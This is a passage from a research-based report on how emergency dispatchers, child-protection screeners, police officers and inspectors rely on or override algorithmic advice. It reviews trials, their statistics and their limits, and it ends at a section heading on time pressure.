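The answer also depends on what acting on an alert involves. Blomberg and colleagues told dispatchers who heeded an alert to send both vehicles immediately. Amann and colleagues describe a milder protocol, in which the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing and may then disregard the alert. Asking again takes a few seconds and is easily worth it at 3.4%. If the caller says the patient is sitting up and talking, the dispatcher is right to ignore the alert, although she would appear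 non-compliant in a log of heeded and ignored alerts.

The time dispatchers took to recognise an arrest is better evidence of under-reliance. They took about 20 seconds after a visible alert, hardly less than the control group, which took about 22 seconds from the moment when the hidden alert would have appeared. Acting on the alert at once would have saved them about 20 seconds. The chance that an alert is right when it first appears is probably between 3.4% and 17.8%, because it may concern an arrest that the dispatcher is about to recognise by herself. That makes a stronger case for beginning to act than the 3.4% figure does.

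Slow use of an alert does not prove undertrust, though. The trial did not measure trust, and a dispatcher who believed the alert might still have spent those 20 seconds confirming that the patient wasn't breathing. Dispatchers also had little chance to learn how reliable the alerts were. The whole centre received about five a day, and 82% of them were false. In 16 months, 22 alerts were for arrests that the dispatcher never recognised, so many dispatchers may never have seen one. Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have given dispatchers more education to improve compliance.

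The trial provides almost no evidence about overtrust. Its main analysis included only confirmed cardiac arrests, so it could detect when dispatchers ignored correct alerts but not when they followed false ones. In 2,764 of the false alerts, about two thirds, the patient got a full cardiac-arrest response. Many of these patients were probably so ill for other reasons that the vehicles would have gone out anyway. But in some of the calls with a visible alert, the dispatcher may have sent them because of the alert. Comparing how often patients with false alerts got a full response in each group would have shown whether this happened, but Blomberg and colleagues report only the combined total.

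### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

The second trial, MADLAD, concerned a slower decision. It ran at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, from February 2021 to December 2024 (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). Nurses there answer the calls and set a priority, and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The trial covered moments when an ambulance came free while two or more adults with low-priority conditions were waiting for one.

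The dispatcher ticked the patients on her screen and pressed a button. In half of the situations, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. In the other half, the system stored the scores and showed nothing. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, decided which patient should go first and sent the ambulance. Before pressing the button, she was supposed to exclude any situation in which something other than medical risk would decide who went first, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. This removed many legitimate reasons for overriding the model.

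The model used the nurses' recorded answers and free-text notes to predict four outcomes, including an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew and a journey to hospital with lights and sirens. Spangler and colleagues judged the decisions by a separate measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which rises as a patient's pulse, breathing, temperature and other vital signs depart from normal. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score. Ties also counted as correct, so a random choice would have been correct more than half the time.

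| How the first patient is chosen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the advice | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| By the model when its confidence is high, otherwise by dispatchers with the advice (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Always by the model (estimate) | 72.2% |

The second and third rows are the actual results of the trial, from 585 situations without advice and 660 with it. The difference of 5.8 points is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they say that changing the random numbers used in that step can determine whether the result is significant. A second measure of need, which combined the outcomes the model predicts, showed a similar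 gain, from 63.0% to 69.6%, but it isn't independent confirmation because it used most of the same situations.

The advice clearly changed what dispatchers did. They sent the ambulance first to the patient the model chose in 54.0% of situations when its choice was hidden, and in 80.9% when they could see it. The 26.9-point difference measures reliance on the advice because it excludes how often dispatchers agreed with the model without seeing its choice.

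However, dispatchers chose when to ask for a comparison. During the study, 12,650 eligible patients waited over 30 minutes for an ambulance to be assigned, usually a sign of shortage, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients in comparisons. Distance or other practical matters will explain some of the gap. But dispatchers with a low opinion of the model could also have chosen not to ask, so the 80.9% may overstate how readily the whole staff would follow advice that appeared automatically.

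### What the Swedish overrides cost

Staff followed the advice in 80.9% of 660 situations and overrode it about 126 times. Always following it would have raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to an estimated 72.2%, a gain of about 26 correct decisions.

The 26 is a net figure. Some overrides corrected a mistake by the model, and others replaced a right choice with a wrong one. If all 126 overrides had done one or the other, 76 would have made the decision worse and 50 better, a difference of 26. Some made no difference, for example because two patients had the same score, so at most 50 can have helped. Staff judgement had some value, but on balance the overrides did harm by this measure.

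Dispatchers also don't seem to have singled out the weaker advice to override. Seeing the advice led them to choose the model's patient in about 178 more situations, which gained them about 38 correct decisions, or 22 for every 100 that changed. In the 126 situations where they overrode the model, following it would have gained 26 correct decisions, or about 20 for every 100. If they had been good at spotting bad advice, the second rate would be much lower than the first, or even negative. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest ability to spot it, but the pattern resembles the invented centre in the switching table, where staff followed good and bad advice equally often.

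The colours were supposed to help with this problem, and the model's confidence was informative. Its choice was correct in 78.5% of situations when the marking was red and 67.4% when it was orange. Yet dispatchers followed red markings 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows of the table show that almost the whole loss, about 23 of the 26 decisions, came from overriding high-confidence advice. If dispatchers had followed the model when its confidence was high and kept their own decisions when it was low, 71.8% of decisions would have been correct. Following the model in the low-confidence cases too would have added only 0.4 points, or about 3 decisions. These estimates, which Spangler and colleagues made after the trial, are less secure than its main result, but they suggest that a centre should pay most attention to overrides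 of high-confidence advice.

It is unclear why dispatchers didn't respond to the colours. Some may have read red and orange as signs of urgency, as people commonly do. The nurses' views may also have mattered more than anything on the screen. Showing staff when a system is likely to be right helps only if they notice the information, understand it and are willing to let it change their decision. The trial did not examine these steps separately.

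An override that lowers the NEWS result can still be a good decision. The model gave higher priority than dispatchers did to patients with breathing difficulty, fever or infection, and to elderly patients with general complaints. These problems often disturb the vital signs used to calculate NEWS. A patient with a painful fracture may have nearly normal vital signs, so a dispatcher who sends her the first ambulance could be making a humane choice that counts as an error under this measure. Crews also examined the second patient later than the first, and the second patient's condition could have changed in the meantime.

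### Reliance over time, and repeated requests for advice

Spangler and colleagues thought staff might follow the model more as it became routine, or less if they lost faith in it. They found no statistically significant change in either direction. The estimated odds of following the advice fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). If that decline were real, compliance would drop from 81% to about 77% in a year, enough to matter to a dispatch centre. The trial therefore shows that reliance didn't collapse over nearly four years, but it doesn't establish that reliance stayed constant.

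Dispatchers with the advice also decided faster. The median time from pressing the button to dispatching the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it, a small but welcome saving for a patient who has already waited half an hour. Shorter discussions with the nurses could explain the difference. If staff catch the model's mistakes in those discussions, faster decisions could also mean less checking. The trial's figures don't show how much of the saving came from less checking, and the researchers had not planned to analyse dispatch times.

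Some dispatchers appear to have tried to get the advice when the trial had withheld it. Spangler and colleagues had anticipated this and programmed the system to keep a repeated comparison of the same patients in its original group, but adding another patient to the list got round the rule. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because a new comparison with the same patients followed before any ambulance had gone out. Of these, 200 were in the control group, more than chance would readily explain. The group with advice also ended up larger, with 660 situations to the control group's 585.

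If dispatchers were pressing the button again to see the model's choice, they wanted its advice, which would be surprising if they distrusted it. The repeated presses also weaken the trial. Dispatchers may have repeated the comparisons they found hardest, which would have removed difficult cases from the control group and made the advice look less useful than it was. Other patterns of repetition could have had the opposite effect. Any distortion was probably small, because patients' age, sex and average NEWS were similar in the two groups. But with a p-value of 0.047, even a small distortion could matter.

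### Ambulance assignment in complex events

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analysed how Israeli ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to medical emergencies. As events became more complex, dispatchers used the system less and chose vehicles manually instead. This is a problem for anyone who buys such a system to help staff with their hardest decisions.

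Using the software less in complex events is sensible if its proposals get worse as events become more complex. If they stay better than the dispatcher's own choices, using it less is under-reliance, and she is giving up help where it is most useful. To tell these cases apart, a centre would have to compare the arrival times of the vehicles dispatchers sent with those of the vehicles the system proposed, separately for simple and complex events.

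Complex events also tend to be stressful and hurried, so time pressure may contribute to the pattern. Experiments can test this more directly than records of ordinary work can.

### Stroke alerts that no dispatcher has yet seen

Trials like these remain rare. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a scoping review from May 2026, found few prospective evaluations of AI in dispatch and cited one randomised trial of support for dispatchers, the Copenhagen trial. Recent work on stroke, another condition that needs fast treatment, still compares models with call-takers' past decisions.

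In another such comparison, a Danish model detected 63% of strokes in calls from 2021, while call-takers had detected 52.7%, according to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. Its positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% against 17.1%, whereas the cardiac-arrest model had found more patients but raised many more false alarms. Staff would therefore have less reason to dismiss the stroke model's alerts, but the Copenhagen trial suggests that a model's better performance may not carry over to the people it advises.

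*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that uses call transcripts and patients' medical histories, based on 2,980 calls to the dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway. The model detected 81.0% of the strokes and correctly cleared 79.6% of the other calls. It flagged 9 of 14 strokes that call-takers had missed, and cleared 9 of 41 patients whom they had wrongly suspected of having a stroke. These two groups are too small to show much about how well the model would complement staff.

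Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, so about 54% of the model's alerts were right. Strokes would be far rarer in daily work. Each year the centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls, and the region has about 650 strokes. Even if every stroke led to an emergency call, the same accuracy would produce about 530 correct alerts and 11,300 false ones, so only roughly 4% of alerts would be right. This estimate is rough, partly because the test left out children and calls about pregnancy or psychiatric illness, and Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the threshold for an alert. But if the centre switched the model on unchanged, dispatchers would see about 30 false alerts a day and would probably soon learn to ignore it.

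### How the task affects reliance

Dispatchers' tasks differed so much between the studies that their compliance rates should not be compared directly. The table also includes Seattle's nurse-line prompts, which are in daily use but have not been tested in a published trial.

| Study | Task | Form of advice | Cost of following wrong advice | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Recognise a cardiac arrest during the call | Alert that appears unasked | Two emergency vehicles go to a patient who is not in arrest | Recognised arrests about as often and as fast as without alerts |
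| Spangler and colleagues | Choose which waiting patient goes first | Marking of one patient, on request | A sicker patient waits longer | Followed the advice in 80.9% of situations |
| *Between Compliance and Complexity* | Assign a vehicle to an emergency | Automatic assignment | A slower or less suitable vehicle goes | Used the system less in complex events |
| Beekman | Decide whether a caller can go to a nurse line | Pop-up prompt | A seriously ill caller may wait hours for an ambulance | Transferred more callers after the prompts began |

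In Sweden, the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients whether or not the dispatcher followed the model, so taking its suggestion used no extra vehicle and had no downside if the patients seemed equally ill. In Copenhagen, following an alert committed two vehicles that might otherwise have stayed available, and four in five alerts were false. The Swedish dispatchers also had more to gain from advice, since without it they did only 6.8 points better than a random choice, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice when they were ready to use it, but the Copenhagen alerts came while dispatchers were talking to frightened callers.

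Any of these differences could explain why one group relied on its software and the other hardly did, and two trials aren't enough to separate their effects. A centre could learn more by varying one difference at a time, for example by showing the same cardiac-arrest alerts at two different thresholds.

Both trials also took place in centres that employ nurses. Spangler and colleagues think dispatchers with less formal training would gain more from advice of the same quality, because their own decisions would be less accurate. That seems likely when the advice is right. But these dispatchers would also have less knowledge to judge it by when it is wrong, and neither trial shows how often they would notice the error.

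In Seattle, wrong advice harms the caller far more than the fire department. A mistaken transfer to the nurse line frees an ambulance, and the dispatcher may never hear what happened to the patient. Over-reliance is therefore more dangerous there than under-reliance, and harder to notice. Beekman reports that Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should next use it for more serious calls. The nearest randomised evidence on such calls is from Copenhagen, where the alerts did not measurably improve recognition.

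## What studies of child protection, police and inspection staff found

The Swedish dispatchers overrode good and bad advice at about the same rate, but they had only minutes to decide and probably had little information that the model lacked. Child-protection staff have more time and more information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault made it possible to test whether this helps them catch bad advice. During its first 17 months, the county's screening tool showed some wrong risk scores on real reports.

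### How the Allegheny hotline uses its score

State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator and a supervisor approves the decision. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners an advisory score, calculated from the county's records on everyone named in the report, such as their past contact with child protection, public welfare and the criminal courts. The score does not take into account what the caller said, which the screener also knows.

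The first version of the tool predicted the chance that someone would report each child again and the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Despite the label, the screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

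De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the allegation and any recent investigation, as well as the score, matter in deciding whether to investigate. A screener could believe a score of 19 and still have good reason to close a report that describes only a messy bedroom. Overrides at this hotline are therefore weaker evidence of undertrust than they would be if the tool predicted the right decision.

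*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in ways they didn't expect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations. This made it hard for them to check the tool against results.

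The findings about the fault concern a version of the tool that the county's screeners no longer use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes a second version, from December 2018, that predicts a different outcome and uses different data sources. By 2024 the software also filled in a default decision for some reports, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The default was to investigate high-risk reports, and to close those with a score of 12 or less if every child was at least seven years old. Supervisors could override these defaults and regularly did.

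### What happened when the scores were wrong

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool with information during a call. Some returned zeros, so a family with a long history of reports could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated afterwards from the correct records. The recalculated score is "true" only in the sense that a working tool would have displayed it. It is still a prediction, and it can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as investigators later identifying a different adult as the suspect.

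Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not investigating the report. They overrode 43% of the labels that the recalculated score showed were wrong, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as evidence that people can recognise some of a system's errors.

The evidence is weaker than it appears. The same three researchers reanalysed the episode with a somewhat different sample and found only 41 wrongly labelled reports. With so few reports, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 9-point difference from 66%.

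The reanalysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) also compared these reports with unlabelled ones, adjusting for the recalculated score, the type of allegation and the individual screener. Its estimates imply that a wrong label made the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high (p = 0.02, which did not meet the stricter 0.01 threshold the researchers had chosen). The investigations that followed also seemed less likely to end with the county offering the family services. These results look like commission errors, although they again rest on 41 reports.

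The two results can both be true, because staff may reject wrong labels more often than right ones and still be swayed by the wrong ones. A manager who made only the first comparison would conclude that staff were catching the errors, while one who made only the second would conclude that they were overtrusting the tool.

The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger because there were many more of them. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second. If staff had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have treated the two groups alike and missed many families who needed help, but they largely avoided these omission errors.

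The fault was not random, however. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other facts about the case which scores it would distort, so the families with low scores may have been at higher risk in ways that were obvious from the call. This makes it hard to say how good the screeners were at spotting errors, but the findings still count against the idea that they followed the score blindly.

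Screeners could have done all this without noticing a fault in the tool. They could still read the correct history in the county's data system, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired since then would do as well. Access to correct information is not enough by itself, since the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment had accurate gauges and still followed wrong directions.

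The screeners also took the tool into account, whatever they thought of it. Fogliato and colleagues recalculated scores for reports from before its introduction and found that staff had investigated 65% of those that would have received the mandatory label. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 77% of reports with that label, while the rate for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%.

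### Overrides and racial disparity

Black children appear in more than half of Allegheny's reports, although Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population. Fogliato and colleagues compared how often the county investigated reports involving a Black child with how often it investigated other reports. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had decided by the score alone.

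| How the decision was made | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 68% investigated | 59% investigated | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Score alone (estimate) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By this count, the tool did not change the gap, and staff kept it smaller than it would have been with the score alone. Saxena and Guha report a similar conclusion from a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, in which workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

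Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without staff. They used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after its introduction. Reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children, and the tool narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default. One of the three researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development of such tools. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes at the agency. The study covers a longer period that includes the tool's second version, which may explain why it found a narrowing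 and Fogliato and colleagues did not.

Decisions by staff using the tool may have been fairer than both the score alone and the decisions staff made before they had it. Neither comparison shows that individual overrides were right, because staff could shrink the racial gap by closing reports about Black children who were in real danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this by using later removals to identify mistaken decisions. They found that needless investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black and White children.

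They also found that racial disparities varied less from screener to screener once the screeners had the tool. Seattle's medical director had hoped the nurse-line prompts would bring similar consistency, but they did not.

### A score that helped although staff did not follow it

A randomised trial in a large Colorado county tested whether children were better off when staff saw a score, which Allegheny's records can't show. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see scores for only a random half of households. The scores ran from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years.

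The score summarised the family's history and, by design, excluded the new allegation. Teams read the allegation aloud first, then looked up the score, then discussed the case until everyone agreed. They didn't have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to track what happened to the children. Access to the score cut hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The injury result misses the conventional threshold for significance, and the index result only just meets it. The researchers named the six components before the trial but did not specify how to combine them, which is another reason for some caution. However,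 all six components fell, and very few studies of AI advice in public services have measured harm to the people affected by the decisions.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. An agency that measured reliance by how closely decisions matched the score would have found none, and might well have concluded that staff undertrusted the tool. Seeing the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate among those with the same score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Among children with the highest score whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score and only about 0.1 above when it had.

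Grimon and Mills think the score redirected the teams' attention. Workers who had a summary of the family's past may have spent less effort piecing it together and more on what was new. The meeting notes partly support this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The differences are small, and the trial can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have helped as much.

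The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The Israeli ambulance dispatchers, by contrast, used their software less as events became more complex. One plausible reason is that their system proposed a complete answer, which they could only accept or replace, while the Colorado score gave the team one more fact to consider.

The teams would probably not have done better by following the score more closely. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. For realistic effects of an investigation, the result was no better than what the teams achieved with the score, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm. In Sweden, by contrast, dispatchers would have done better if they had always followed the model's advice. But the Swedish model ranked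 patients for the exact decision dispatchers had to make, while the Colorado score covered only part of what social workers had to consider.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors seem to have acted on the score more directly than the Colorado teams did. They were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a risk score is more relevant to that decision.

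In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared about 130,000 decisions in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation meant that teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, made no difference to higher-risk ones, and had less effect as time went on. The fading effect may reflect growing undertrust, with staff losing interest in the score. But the difference between sessions could also have shrunk because staff learned from the morning scores what a low-risk report looks like and applied that in the afternoon.

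### Advice that matches what staff already think

Social workers in Allegheny and Colorado improved on algorithmic scores by using information the scores left out. Experiments with police officers suggest that staff also sometimes override a tool only to defend their first impression, which can look just as independent.

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose which of two places to go to to intercept the suspects, with advice from a mock AI system. Interviews with police had established which place officers would naturally favour. For example, cash-machine robbers usually flee by motorway, so most officers would go to the junction. The system recommended either that place or the other one, with or without an explanation.

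On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 when it matched ordinary police judgement and about 4.9 when it didn't. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought, but their figures don't support a claim this strong. Officers rated their trust in advice that didn't match their view at 4.9, above the midpoint of the scale, so they trusted it somewhat less but did not dismiss it. Officers who followed matching advice may have gone to the same place without it, so their choice doesn't show that they relied on it. The experiment included a group that received no advice, which could have helped to separate agreement from reliance, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because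 it didn't bear on their hypotheses. The scenarios also had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the officers should have followed the advice more.

A later experiment did mark answers as right or wrong. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 online volunteers to choose areas for police patrols over eight rounds. They saw an investigator's notes, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Explanations, whether in words, pictures or both, did not help either group judge when to trust the AI.

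Half of the retired officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the AI's recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues think the officers were using the AI to confirm their intuition. They chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds. The researchers had designed the experiment so that the notes pointed to the right area in five rounds and the AI in four, which means the officers would have done slightly better by always following the notes. Thinking first evidently didn't help them tell which source to believe. However, the sample is tiny, with about three officers for each type of explanation, and the researchers had to invent the right answers because nobody can know the best place for a patrol.

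By contrast, twelve of the volunteers said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

Emergency officials were also considerably more likely to adopt AI recommendations that matched the way they reasoned, according to an experiment by Zhong and Xu with 322 officials in China, published in *Risk Analysis*. An empathetic tone had a weaker effect. Zhong and Xu suggest that matching advice gives officials a rationale they can defend if something goes wrong. If so, an official might reject advice she believes is right because she couldn't explain it to an inquiry. Her behaviour would look like confirmation bias, although her judgement of the advice was sound.

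The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc have studied a more troubling form of the same tendency. They call it selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. In Dutch experiments first published in 2022, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in a further experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the civil servants were wary after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check families who claimed childcare benefits.

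Selten and colleagues present their results as consistent with this work, but rejecting advice because of a stereotype is very different from rejecting it because of professional knowledge. An officer who expects robbers to take the motorway may well be right. Selective adherence was found among members of the public but wasn't found among civil servants, so a city shouldn't assume that its own staff behave as volunteers do. Nor should it assume that the civil servants' caution would last long after the scandal had left the news.

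### Restaurant inspections in Boston

The losses from overrides are easier to see in restaurant inspections, because inspectors who visit a kitchen find out how many violations it has. Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues studied a Boston pilot that gave inspectors a list of restaurants ranked by predicted violations. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), they compared a simple algorithm with a more sophisticated one and found that both substantially improved prediction.

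The gains did not lead to better decisions. Inspectors often used their authority to override the ranking, partly to serve the department's other aims, and their overrides did not improve results. Visits to restaurants with few violations took time away from those with many. The simple algorithm's success suggests that the department would have gained more from studying why inspectors overrode the ranking than from buying a better model.

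Inspectors sometimes have good reason to depart from a ranking, even if they find fewer violations as a result. An inspector who visits two restaurants on the same street saves a journey, and one who goes to a low-ranked restaurant after a complaint of food poisoning has information that the ranking may lack. But a department has to decide how many violations it is prepared to miss to shorten journeys. If inspectors each make that choice themselves, probably nobody will notice how many violations are missed in total.

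### When an override corrects the system

Staff can correct a system when they have relevant information that it lacks, or when the decision has an aim that the system doesn't take into account. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account and the family's correct records. The Colorado teams had the new allegation and knew that the score left it out. The Dutch officers had a general belief about how robbers escape, which software could have learned from past cases as easily as they had. An override based on such a belief returns to the person's earlier view without adding new information. That view may still be better, but only if the person judges such cases more accurately than the system does.

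By this standard, dispatchers are often in a weaker position than child-protection screeners. Software that analyses an emergency call works from the same conversation the call-taker hears, and the Swedish model used the nurses' own notes. This may partly explain why the Swedish overrides did more harm than good on balance. A dispatcher's overrides are more likely to help when they are based on information the software lacks, such as a closed bridge or an address that crews know is hard to reach.

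A centre can look for the difference in its own records. Suppose dispatchers override 100 recommendations, and for 40 of them they can name a specific fact that the software lacked. The dispatcher turns out to be right in 30 of those 40 cases, but in only 20 of the other 60. These dispatchers improve on the system when they have information of their own, and usually make the decision worse when they don't. A centre that looked only at the overall figure, 50 right out of 100, would miss this and could conclude that overrides are no better than chance. Staff should name the fact before the outcome is known, because it is easy to find a good reason afterwards for an override that turned out well.

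## Checking whether stress and time pressure change reliance

A dispatcher can use a fact the software lacks only if she has time to notice it. On a busy night she may not, and her manager may blame the resulting mistakes on stress. "Stress" can refer to at least four conditions, each of which could increase or decrease reliance on the software.

| Condition | Example | Why reliance could rise | Why it could fall |
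|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | A child is choking | She has no time to check the advice | She has no time to read it |
| Workload | She is listening, typing and searching for an address | Following the advice frees her attention for other tasks | She doesn't notice the alert |
| Complexity | Two callers give conflicting accounts of the same fight | She is unsure of her own judgement | She suspects the software has missed something |
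| Acute bodily stress | Her heart is racing after a caller screamed | She takes the first suggestion without thinking it through | She falls back on habit |

Stress, time pressure and heavy workload tend to occur together, and experiments don't always separate them. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the timing of a missile-planning task, expecting people to rely on automation to cope with the added workload. A change in behaviour there could come from either the time pressure or the workload. None of the experiments in this section used working dispatchers.

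### Less time to decide

Experiments have not uniformly found that time pressure increases reliance on AI, although some researchers regard the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, uses it to validate a new measure of reliance, assuming that a valid measure should give higher scores to people who have one hour for a programming task than to people who have four.

As expected, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended on an automated aid more when they were under time pressure. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, by reducing under-reliance, and worsened them when it wasn't, by causing over-reliance.

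In the most informative experiment on AI advice, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had 316 online volunteers spend 20 minutes on logic puzzles that involved prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, although they could carry on. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle and was wrong or inferior, volunteers gave the same answer as the AI 41% of the time without a timer and 59% with one.

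Relying more on the AI under time pressure was a reasonable response, even though it looks like over-reliance. Volunteers who worked without AI scored 66% without the timer and 51% with it, while those who saw the advice from the start scored 77% and 74%. The AI alone would have scored about 70%, so its lead over an unaided person grew from 4 points to 19 when the timer was on. Some of the extra acceptance was probably also a sensible shortcut, because a volunteer could quickly confirm that an inferior medicine was correct and move on to the next alien.

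A manager can't assume that something has gone wrong when dispatchers rely on the software more in busy hours. If hurry harms their judgement more than it harms the software's advice, they should follow the software more often. They should follow it less often if busy periods bring calls that the software handles badly, for example because people are shouting in the background.

Professionals showed a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

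The countdown didn't make participants abandon correct judgements more often. In each condition, 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but 19 cases per condition is very few. Across all the images, the advice reduced the average error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

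The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may also be partly a measurement artefact. A pathologist who estimates the same image twice will rarely give the same figure, even without advice, yet any movement from the first estimate is counted as reliance. If hurried estimates vary more, measured reliance will rise even if pathologists give the AI's advice no more weight. A second unaided round would have shown how much estimates change without advice.

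*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another experiment on pathologists, found that under time pressure, how far they followed the AI depended less on how close its figure was to their own. This is relevant to the Dutch police officers who preferred advice that matched their own view. People in a hurry seem to have become less selective about advice, which would reduce confirmation bias and increase automation bias at once.

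### Whether the clock runs before or after the advice

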